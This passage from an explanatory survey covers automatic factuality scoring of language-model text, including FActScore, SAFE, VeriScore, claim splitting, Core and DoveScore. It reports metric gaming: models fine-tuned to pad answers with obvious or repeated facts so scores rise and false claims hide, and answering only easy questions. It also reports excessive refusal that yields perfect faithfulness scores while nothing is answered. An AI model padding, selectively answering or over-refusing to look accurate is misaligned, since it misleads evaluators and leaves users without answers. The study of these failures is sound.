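A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers, so refusals don't count. Sentences are too coarse to score as single units, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

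Min and colleagues state three assumptions:

- Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.
- Every claim is equally important.
- The pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend, even for biographies, because it gives a false claim that someone was convicted of murder the same weight as a wrong middle name.

To get a human standard, annotators corrected the claims InstructGPT had split from the text, and others checked them against Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT's own biographies scored 42.5%, ChatGPT's 58.3%, and those from PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

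### How close the automatic scores are

Min and colleagues report that their automatic version comes within two percentage points of the human score, but this holds only if the evaluator picks the best judge for each system. One judge is ChatGPT. The other combines a small LLaMA model with a test of how probable each word of the claim is, and a claim has to pass both.

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaces the commercial models with open ones, which anyone can download and rerun. The table compares judges from both papers on the same human-checked biographies.

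| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA with word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Gemma (open) | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Olmo (open) | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

All four judges rank the three systems correctly, but none is within two points of the human score for all three. Someone evaluating a new model can't know in advance which judge will come closest to the human score, so Min and colleagues recommend running both of theirs.

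A judge can also estimate the average score accurately while misjudging many individual claims. ChatGPT judged individual claims better, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, which raised the score. The LLaMA combination made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out. A developer might therefore prefer the LLaMA combination for ranking models, but ChatGPT would be better for finding and correcting false claims.

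Lage and Ostermann's final version uses Olmo to split the text and Gemma to judge the claims. Across ten models, its scores correlated at over 0.99 with those of both original versions, but its absolute scores were much lower. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% with the ChatGPT judge, 59.9% with the LLaMA combination and 50.1% with the open models. Nobody checked those biographies by hand, so it is unclear which figure is most accurate.

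The high correlation is also less impressive because the ten models' scores were so spread out, from 17% to 73% with the ChatGPT judge. The two original versions ranked the top two models in opposite orders, with GPT-4 first under one and ChatGPT first under the other. FActScore seems reliable for ranking models whose scores are far apart, but a single score is weak evidence of what share of a model's claims are true.

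### The restaurant sentence as claims

The sentence "The Eagle serves cheap sushi by the river and is popular with students" splits into about four claims, which an evaluator can check against the restaurant's record.

| Claim | Entry in the record | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Eagle serves sushi. | food: Japanese | Depends on how strict the judge is |
| The Eagle is cheap. | price: cheap | Supported |
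| The Eagle is by the river. | area: riverside | Supported |
| The Eagle is popular with students. | None | The record can't settle it |

The score is 75% if the judge accepts "sushi" and 50% if not. A slot aligner with the right dictionary entries would report no errors, because it skips the last phrase. Splitting the text into claims fixes this, the most obvious fault of slot counting.

The record contains no evidence about students, so the claim is an error in a test of faithfulness to the record. In a test of factuality, the right verdict is "unknown", though a judge with a search engine might find a student newspaper that recommends The Eagle and mark the claim as supported.

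### Which claims to check

FActScore's splitter extracts everything, which works for biographies but not for texts that mix facts with advice, opinions and jokes. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the method to other subjects. It adds one step that rewrites vague claims and another that removes claims irrelevant to the question, then checks the rest against Google search results instead of Wikipedia.

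*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE's splitter still produced claims that don't need checking, such as "3.2 is a number", and claims that can't be checked, such as "I am 1000% better". SAFE also split some sentences too finely. From one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena, it extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Its relevance step also removed some checkable claims.

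VeriScore extracts only *verifiable claims*. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. The model reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after it to replace pronouns with names. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. With GPT-4 as the extractor, VeriScore found 1.90 claims per sentence in answers to history questions but only 0.03 in short stories, so the filter works roughly as intended.

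Three raters compared the lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. But the test favoured VeriScore, because Song and colleagues told the raters to choose the list with the least unverifiable content and ran SAFE without its relevance step to save time and money.

Both methods also reward a text for making enough supported claims. If S is the number of supported claims and K is a target number, then

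recall = min(S / K, 1),

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and precision. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that models make in response to similar prompts. The method is still in use, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5 as its main measure.

### Limits that come back

A splitter can list any claim in the text, but the evaluator still decides what to check the claims against, which claims to leave out and which verdicts to allow. Each of these decisions can bring back a problem of fixed schemas.

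Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Individual sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them, but another seven were errors only because the relevant page didn't mention them. One of the seven was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, and neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. Counting such claims as errors applies the closed-world assumption to an encyclopedia, which penalizes true claims about people with short pages.

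A search engine covers more than a fixed set of documents, but its results change over time and can include unreliable pages. *HalluLens* (2025) therefore considers search suitable for testing whether claims are currently true, and a fixed set suitable for testing whether a model departs from its training data.

The choice of source may not always matter much. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia, and the counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with the original counts at 0.93 and 0.82. But longer answers tend to have more claims of both kinds, so some of that correlation may only reflect length.

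*VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor to VeriScore, adds to the definition of a claim that it should be verifiable against a reliable source such as Wikipedia. What the source is expected to cover then helps determine what counts as a claim. If the extractor treats "popular with students" as an opinion and drops it, the restaurant sentence can score 100%.

The rule therefore excludes some content, as a schema does, but it is harder to see what it excludes. Anyone can read the eight attributes of the restaurant data and work out what they leave out. With VeriScore, a language model decides what to leave out, sentence by sentence. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is only a working one. For example, they can't say whether the claim that a karate title in 1968 solidified Chuck Norris's standing as a martial artist describes one state, or an event and two states.

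**The choice of verdicts.** Song and colleagues asked people to compare 320 claims with search results, and allowed three verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

VeriScore merges the last two into "unsupported", partly because contradictions were rare. In this sample, the search results clearly contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims in the merged group. For another seven, some results supported part of the claim and others contradicted it. A later check included the claim that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results never mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so the claim counted as unsupported, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had made it up.

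Some newer methods keep the undecided cases separate for longer. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) also drops the assumption that sources never conflict. It gives each claim a starting probability of 0.5 and each retrieved passage a high one, such as 0.99. It then estimates which passages support or contradict the claim, and which contradict each other. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, so the claim has a 0.32 probability of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59.

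But when the program calculates precision, it counts only claims with a probability above 0.5. A claim with no relevant evidence stays at 0.5 and lowers the score as much as a false one. The paper also proposes averaging −P log P over all the claims, where P is a claim's probability of being true, and treats a result near 0 as a sign of truthfulness. But −P log P also approaches 0 as P approaches 0, so a text whose claims are almost certainly all false would also score near 0.

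*Faithful or Findable?* (Terrenzi and Ayvaz, 2026) reports undecided claims as a separate category, in a task much like the one with the restaurant sentence. Language models described datasets stored as triples, to help people find the datasets through search. A second model split the descriptions into claims, and an LLM judge compared the claims with whatever evidence the first model had received.

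| Material given to the writer | Supported | Partly supported | Contradicted | Insufficient evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original description | 52.8% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 33.4% |
| Original description and a summary of the data | 81.5% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 12.4% |

In both rows, far more claims lacked evidence than conflicted with it. Dropping the undecided claims would have raised the supported shares to 79% and 93% and narrowed the gap between the two writers from 29 points to 14. Counting undecided claims as errors is reasonable here because each writer had only the listed material.

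### Claims that make sense on their own

Splitting can also remove information that a judge needs. Suppose a text reads, "Marco Pantani entered the Tour de France as an outsider. He won it in 1998." A judge can't check the second sentence alone, because "he" could be anyone and "it" could be any competition. If a search finds a page about the winner of a different 1998 event, the judge might accept the claim because of that page.

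*Decontextualisation* means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning outside the text. Here the result would be "Marco Pantani won the Tour de France in 1998." FActScore mostly avoids the need for this because each biography has a single subject, whose name is part of every search. This approach is harder to apply to texts about several people.

A name may not be enough to identify someone either. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, a name shared by more than one athlete. If a text about the footballer says "Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships", a judge that reads a page about the other athlete might accept the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents the mistake. Also adding her date of birth and club would make the claim harder to confirm, because many reliable pages about her would not include those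 details. If the date were wrong, the judge would also reject an otherwise true claim.

Gunjal and Durrett call a claim *molecular* if it has just enough context to identify what it is about. More precisely, among all the rewrites that make a claim unambiguous, the evaluator should choose the one that the most documents fully support. Their program approximates this by first having a language model decide whether the subject's name is ambiguous and what kind of detail, such as a profession, would resolve the ambiguity. The model then adds that detail to the claim.

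One study tested four versions of 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. The study also included a manual review of 25 rewritten claims per method.

| Version | Accuracy | Average words | Still ambiguous | Too much added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic, not rewritten | 68.7% | 7.6 | not reviewed | not reviewed |
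| SAFE's rewriting step | 73.4% | 9.9 | 76% | 0% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 15.0 | 24% | 24% |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 15.6 | 28% | 56% |

All three rewrites improved accuracy. The simple prompt had the highest accuracy but often added too much, while SAFE's claims were short but usually still ambiguous. Molecular claims had the best balance, although 25 claims is a small sample. None of the methods caught errors well in this difficult set. The judge's accuracy on unsupported claims was 22.4% without rewriting and 38.8% with molecular claims.

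### Free claims and fixed frames

An evaluator could keep some of a schema's structure by requiring every claim to fit the same frame. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested a frame with six slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. A language model fills the slots that apply to a claim and, for each one, looks in the evidence for a phrase that supports or contradicts it. A program then combines the results into a verdict on the claim.

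They compared this with checking the whole claim and with splitting it freely into atomic claims. They also tried a repaired version of the frame, in which the model rechecks the full claim after filling the slots. The table shows the accuracy of three small open models on 1,000 short claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia.

| Model | Whole claim | Six slots | Six slots, then recheck | Free splitting |
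| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 64.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 81.7% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 88.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 88.7% | 61.1% | 78.7% | 93.3% |

The frame lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 points. Free splitting improved accuracy for two of the models and lowered it by at most 7.4 points on any of the four datasets.

The frame does so much damage because a short claim usually contains only one fact, which the slots break apart. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" becomes *who: Marie Curie*, *what: was born* and *where: Warsaw*. "Warsaw" alone is neither true nor false. Evidence that Curie was born in 1867 and later visited Warsaw would fill all three slots without supporting the claim. The phrase "the Warsaw-born physicist" in the evidence would support the claim, but the model might find no separate phrase for the "what" slot and reject the claim. A free splitter would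 leave the sentence as it is.

Each FEVER claim in the test also came with only one sentence of evidence, so no second passage could make up for a slot that the model failed to fill. The losses were smaller, between 0.7 and 8.6 points, on 5PILS, a dataset with several documents per claim.

Dey and Collomosse keep the frame despite these results because fixed slots make it easier to see what went wrong, such as evidence that concerned the wrong date. Structure can also improve the evidence that a model cites. On another dataset with several documents per claim, Llama3.1-8B was right 67.4% of the time when it checked claims whole, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited text that implied the claim. With the six slots, its accuracy fell to 51.4%, but that share rose to 72.5%. Free splitting was in between on both measures, at 60.0% and 64.7%.

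TriQua is a looser compromise. It represents every claim as a triple and adds qualifiers, such as dates and conditions, only where the claim needs them. Liu and colleagues used it to extract 3,565 facts from biographies written by ChatGPT, and 44% of these facts had at least one qualifier.

They also used GPT-4's answers about a wide range of subjects, including abstract ones, to compare it with plain triples and VeriScore's sentences. Two LLM judges decided whether each extracted claim followed from the text and whether it made sense on its own. The figures below come from one of these judges, a Qwen3.5 model.

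| Form of claim | Claims extracted | Follows from the text | Makes sense alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain triples | 5,198 | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore's sentences | 10,686 | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | 10,032 | 98.5% | 95.4% |

Plain triples did worst on both measures and produced about half as many claims as the other two methods, although all three had extracted similar numbers of claims from biographies. The triples may therefore have missed much of the abstract material. VeriScore's sentences were the easiest to understand on their own, but they sometimes included context that wasn't in the text.

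Much of TriQua's advantage in matching human scores for biographies comes from giving partial credit by scoring a triple and its qualifiers separately. When Liu and colleagues scored them as a single unit, the average error rose from about 8 percentage points to between 9 and 10. TriQua also counts a repeated qualifier only once, because the reader learns it only once. For example, if a text says that Ronaldo won two trophies at Corinthians, both facts may carry the qualifier "played for Corinthians".

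### Splitting less

Even TriQua didn't beat the simplest method, checking each claim whole, on short claims. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on CLEARFACTS, a collection of difficult claims paired with evidence. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, whole-claim checking had an F1 score of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua, 83.6% for VeriScore and 81.1% for plain triples. With a smaller version of the model, the lead of whole-claim checking over TriQua grew to four points.

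One reason is that a claim fails if any of its parts fails. If a judge accepts each true part 95% of the time, independently, it will accept a true claim with four parts only 81% of the time. In the test, the judge also has the right evidence from the start, so splitting can't help by making searches more precise.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole where possible. It marks which things in a sentence are directly linked, such as a discoverer and a discovery. If the links form one compact group, a language model checks the whole sentence against search results. Otherwise, the model checks each link separately, with the full sentence as context, and runs new searches for any that remain unresolved.

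They compared it with earlier methods on sentences from long answers. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. FastFact uses fewer resources and relies more on the model's own memory.

| Method | Units checked per answer | Sentences with a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 94.0 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| FastFact | 17.3 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
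| ElementCheck | 17.5 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

All four used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, so stronger models would probably do better. SAFE's result is close to chance, but the scoring penalized methods that split sentences into many claims, because a sentence failed if any of its claims failed. SAFE produced about three claims per sentence.

On the 2,468 sentences for which VeriScore, FastFact and ElementCheck all gave a verdict, VeriScore and ElementCheck were equally accurate, at about 74%. When the methods also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from unresolved ones, ElementCheck was more accurate, at 57% compared with 52% for VeriScore. Verifying whole sentences takes about half as many checks, but these results don't show that it is clearly more accurate for yes-or-no verdicts.

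Other researchers train the splitter to suit the judge instead. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes two such systems, one of which raised fact-checking F1 by up to 6.24 points. But the list of claims then depends on the judge, so two evaluators with different judges may count different claims in the same text.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, better searching mattered more than the choice of unit. With one search per sentence, GPT-4o-mini caught 16% of the unsupported sentences. When the program rewrote the unresolved parts as new claims and searched again, it caught 52%.

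## How the choice of claims changes the score

The invented sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in physics and medicine" contains four pieces of information, one of which is false because her second prize was for chemistry. The sentence's score depends on how a program splits it into claims.

| Claims | Supported | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Born in Warsaw / born in 1867 / won the physics prize / won the medicine prize | 3 of 4 | 75% |
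| Born in Warsaw in 1867 / won prizes in physics and medicine | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The designer of a schema makes this choice once, for every text. Without a schema, the program makes it again for each sentence.

The choice of claims can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models each write ten sentences with four facts in each. Model A makes one error in every sentence, and model B gets all four facts wrong in four sentences and makes no other errors. If each fact is a claim, model A scores 75% and model B 60%. If each sentence is a claim, model A scores 0% and model B still scores 60%.

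### The same biographies, split seven ways

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect by changing only the splitter. They took 500 biographies from each of 12 language models and scored them with FActScore, which reports the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The table shows four of their seven splitters.

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Average score, 12 models | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B |
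| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% | 46.9% |
| Prompt from WiCE, an entailment dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% | 42.8% |
| Prompt with very fine-grained examples | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| Grammar parser | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 comes first with six of the splitters but third with the grammar parser. The parser splits sentences poorly, and only 86% of its claims follow from the original sentence. One that doesn't is "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". But removing such claims only narrows the gap between the parser and FActScore's prompt from 11 points to 10. Wanner and colleagues suspect that many of the parser's claims are too odd to confirm with Wikipedia, such as "Rights are civil", which came from a mention of civil rights.

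Without the parser, the average score varies by only 2.3 points, but that is enough to reorder models with similar scores. For example, Alpaca 65B scores 3.9 points higher than InstructGPT with the fine-grained examples and 0.4 points lower with the WiCE prompt.

The WiCE prompt and the fine-grained examples produce the same average, although one yields less than half as many claims as the other. The Curie sentence suggests that larger claims should fail more often. One possible reason they don't is that checkers accept them too easily. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the checking model often accepted a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

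### How many facts are in a sentence?

People and programs often split the same sentence into different numbers of claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT disagreed on the number for 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of these and fewer for 18. When the numbers matched, the claims were worded nearly the same.

Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, had less success with German administrative documents. They wrote detailed guidelines and revised them several times, but agreement still varied widely between people, between language models, and between people and models. The annotators differed most on how finely to split conditions and lists, and on whether to repeat a condition in every claim it applies to. Only three documents had two human annotators, and rules full of conditions are probably harder to split than biographies.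 But the number of facts can be unclear even in a simple sentence, such as the researchers' example, "The dog was brown and very tall".

Mistakes in splitting may matter less than these differences. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports problems with the splitting of 11 out of 120 text segments. Some claims had changed slightly in meaning, some still contained several facts, and some had unresolved pronouns. Correcting the claims by hand changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. This is good evidence that a careful splitter adds little noise, but the comparison didn't test the effect of using another careful splitter that preferred larger or smaller claims throughout.

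### Does splitting make the verdicts more accurate?

Evidence is mixed on whether smaller claims lead to more accurate verdicts. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking claims whole with splitting them into parts, usually two to four. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, while specialised checkers improved in some cases and got worse in others. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four.

Splitting a claim into parts seems to help most when each part gets its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports a gain of about 6 points in F1 on PHEMEPlus, a collection of rumours, when the checker received matching evidence for every part. The gain disappeared when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting claims without giving each part its own evidence lowered F1 by almost 7 points.

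Splitting a claim can also distract a model. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions reduced accuracy, mainly because some of the questions led the model to reason about side issues.

The best claim size also depends on the checker and the length of the text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) finds that a checker's confidence correlates closely with its accuracy across claim sizes. It proposes using that confidence, which requires no human labels, to decide how finely to split claims. This could improve the verdicts, but two evaluators with different checkers would then count different claims.

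Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, tested what splitting contributes when a single model does all the work. Their instructions have three steps:

1. Split the text into smaller claims.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the source that supports or contradicts it, and label the claim as supported, contradicted or neither.
3. Accept the text only if every claim is supported.

Compared with a plain request for a verdict, the instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points for four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and by 1.9 points for four ordinary models. The researchers then added the instructions one at a time, testing all eight models on 100 examples from each of three datasets.

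| Instructions | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 71.0% | 82.6% | 68.8% | 74.1% |
| Split into claims | 71.1% | 80.5% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Also separate "contradicted" from "neither" | 73.1% | 79.5% | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| Also find the relevant passage | 74.5% | 83.1% | 71.6% | 76.4% |

Splitting alone slightly lowered the average, and the improvement came with the other instructions. But the researchers never tested the passage search without splitting, so small claims may have made the search easier. In a manual check of two reasoning models, the full instructions raised the share of claims with correctly identified evidence from about 70% to at least 97%, and the number of claims per text from about 1.6 to 3.

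According to Eliav and colleagues, large claims need evidence from several places and are hard to judge, while very small claims make the splitter more likely to invent or omit information.

### Measuring the quality of a split

If the score depends on the splitter, evaluators need a way to check the splitter itself. Wanner and colleagues count how many of its claims the original sentence supports, and prefer the splitter with the highest count. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a splitter could raise this count by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly, and proposes three measures instead:

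- **Completeness** is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the claims together imply the original text.
- **Correctness** is the share of the claims that the original text implies.
- **Semantic entropy** measures how varied the claims are.

To calculate the entropy, a program groups claims that overlap in meaning and computes

entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of the claims in group C. For the Curie sentence, four separate claims have an entropy of 1.39 (with natural logarithms), two have 0.69, and the unsplit sentence has 0. If one of the four claims merely paraphrased another, the entropy would fall to 1.04.

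The three measures offset each other's weaknesses. A splitter that returns the sentence unchanged scores 100% on completeness and correctness but has zero entropy. One that invents unrelated claims has high entropy but does badly on the other two measures, as the small model Llama-3.2-3B did with an entropy of 2.62 and a correctness of 11%. But entropy rises with the number of distinct claims, so the measures favour the split that gives the Curie sentence 75% and can't establish that this score is right.

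Huang also used the measures as rewards to train a splitter called DecModel. The largest version reached 93.7% completeness and 99.0% correctness. Without the reward training, the same model reached 93.7% and 98.9%, and its entropy was only slightly lower.

Scoring well at splitting claims did not lead to more accurate verdicts either. Huang tested seven fact-checking programs on whole claims and on DecModel's splits, and all seven were 0.1 to 6.6 points less accurate with the splits. Huang attributes this to the rule that a claim passes only if every part does, since a split can include minor details that are hard to confirm. With GPT-4's splits, three of the programs improved, three got worse and one stayed the same.

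### Padding with safe claims

A model can also raise its score by writing obvious statements, which are almost always true, or by repeating true ones. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exploited this by fine-tuning some versions of Mistral-7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of obvious facts, and other versions to repeat themselves. The table shows the models' FActScores with and without Core, the correction the researchers propose.

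| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the correction, GPT-2 scores 28 points higher than an ordinary Mistral, even though GPT-2's text contains almost no information. Repetition works less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to generate a true fact before it can repeat one.

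Padding can also hide false statements. The researchers took ordinary biographies and made each supported claim false with a probability of one half. After they added enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

Core works between splitting and checking. It selects some of the claims, and only these count towards the score. Each claim i has a weight wᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The program then maximizes

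Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i implies claim j or the reverse.

Core cannot keep two claims if one implies the other, so ten paraphrases of "Biden is a human" count at most once. A minimum share of the claims it selects must also follow from the sentences they came from.

The weight measures how informative a claim is. The evaluator lists statements that are true of almost anyone the text could be about, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". If H is that list, the weight of a claim c is

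w(c) = −log P(c | H).

A claim's weight is close to zero when the claim is nearly certain given the list, and rises as the claim becomes less likely. Core drops any claim that the list implies.

The weights also affect the size of the claims that Core selects. Suppose a model doesn't know how a coin landed and writes that it landed both heads and tails. The splitter produces three claims:

- The coin landed heads and tails.
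- The coin landed heads.
- The coin landed tails.

The combined claim implies both simple claims, so Core can keep either the combined claim or the two simple ones. With equal weights, it keeps the two simple ones because their total weight is higher. One of them must be true, so the model scores 50% for listing every possibility. With informativeness weights, each simple claim has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.69, for a total of 1.39. The combined claim is practically impossible, and even a probability of 0.01 would give it a weight of 4.6, so Core keeps it and the model scores 0%.

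In general, Core selects a combined claim over its separate parts when the combined claim's probability is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities. Core therefore has an explicit rule for what counts as one claim, but the result depends on a language model's probability estimates.

Core also lowers the scores of some ordinary texts. On medical questions checked with SAFE, the score for Mistral's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, while the score for its repetitive answers fell from 87.3% to 1.8%. The weights only decide which claims Core keeps, so all the selected claims still count equally.

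### True claims that add up to a false text

A text can mislead even when every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Llama-2-13b-chat combined the two in one biography, so a reader would conclude that the swimmer died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim in the biography for one man or the other, so its FActScore is 100%.

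D-FActScore, Chiang and Lee's version of FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to one Wikipedia page and checks the group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both metrics to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
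| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama drops from second to third. It copied accurately from the passages it received, which FActScore rewards, but it mixed up people with the same name more often than Tulu did. The researchers chose only names that several people share, and the passages often described more than one of them, so the gap should be much smaller for most biographies.

An automatic version of D-FActScore ranks the three models in the same order as the annotators, but its scores are up to 8 points too high. It also deals only with confused identities. It would miss the error in Chiang and Lee's example, a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Japan's highest mountain is Mount Fuji. Both halves are true, but the causal link between them is false, and that link is lost when a program splits the sentence at "because".

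The order of events can be lost in the same way. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story that followed the shuffled order. In one example, Mike was violent before Amy left him and went out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

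The researchers used the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well different methods tell the true summaries from the altered ones. FActScore scored 0.50, while GPT-4o-mini, which FActScore used here to check each claim, scored 0.64 when it judged the whole text at once. In this case, splitting the text into claims removed the information needed to tell the summaries apart.

Their own method, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and also checks the order of the events:

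DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D,

where

- α is the share of claims that describe events
- E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports
- O is 1 minus the share of pairs of supported events that are in the wrong order.

If every claim in a text is true, but half of the claims are events and these are in reverse order, FActScore is 100% and DoveScore is 50%. On MontageLie, however, DoveScore's AUC was only 0.65, barely better than that of GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. Language models wrote all of MontageLie's altered stories, and current models might be considerably better than GPT-4o-mini at spotting them.

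### Omissions and refusals

A model can easily avoid unsupported claims by leaving things out. A text with no claims has a precision of 0 divided by 0, so the evaluator has to decide how to treat it. FActScore ignores refusals, so a model can improve its score by answering only the questions it finds easy. If the evaluator instead counts a refusal as faithful, a model that refuses everything scores 100%.

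Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) found something similar in a test of long documents, *Not All Needles Are Found*. They planted invented facts in Balzac's novels and questioned four models. Some questions asked for a planted fact, some required an inference from the facts, and others tested whether the model would make up an answer. They used both a standard prompt and a strict one that told the model not to make anything up. The table shows the results for ChatGPT-5-mini with the longest text it could accept.

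| Position of the facts | Prompt | Facts found | Correct inferences | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Together in one paragraph | Standard | 89% | 88% | 73% |
| Together in one paragraph | Strict | 72% | 68% | 90% |
| Scattered, mostly near the middle | Standard | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Scattered, mostly near the middle | Strict | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the model has a perfect faithfulness score but answered no questions about the planted facts correctly. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute this to excessive refusal and call it "Faithfulness Masking". The figures for scattered facts come from only about ten questions of each type. The strict prompt can also improve faithfulness while the model still finds nearly all the facts. When the facts were in one paragraph, averaged over all text lengths, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's faithfulness from 86.7% to 91.2%, and the share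 of facts the model found fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%.

The researchers could measure what the models missed because they had a full list of the facts they had planted. Most open-ended text has no such list. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that neither FActScore nor their own measure of splitting can detect relevant information that a text leaves out.

One substitute is to penalize short texts or to set a target number of supported claims, as SAFE and VeriScore do. This discourages refusals, but any supported claim counts. If the target is 20, a biography with 20 true variations on "he is a footballer" has perfect precision and recall. Core would remove the repetition, but Jiang and colleagues point out that even without duplicates, more claims do not always mean better recall. Twenty different facts about a footballer's childhood would also reach the target without mentioning his career.

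An evaluator can instead split an expert's text into claims and count how many of them the model's text covers. This identifies specific omissions, but the splitting program now also determines the denominator. If the expert's text contains the correct version of the Curie sentence, leaving out her birthplace lowers recall by a quarter when the program splits the sentence into four claims, and by half when it splits it into two. The expert may also have left out relevant facts, in which case the model gets no credit for including them.

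With a fixed schema, the evaluator starts with a list of the expected facts, so a program can identify each one that is missing. Recall is zero for a model that writes nothing, and also for one that writes a page of statements such as "The Eagle is a place". This ability to detect omissions is the strongest argument for a schema over free splitting, provided that the record contains the facts a reader needs.

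## Whether closed-world scores carry over to open-ended text

Checking a model's restaurant descriptions against the records finds errors only about food, price and a few other attributes. To conclude from a low error count that the model rarely makes things up, a developer has to assume that errors about these attributes correlate with errors about everything else. Researchers can test that assumption.

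### Four kinds of evidence for validity

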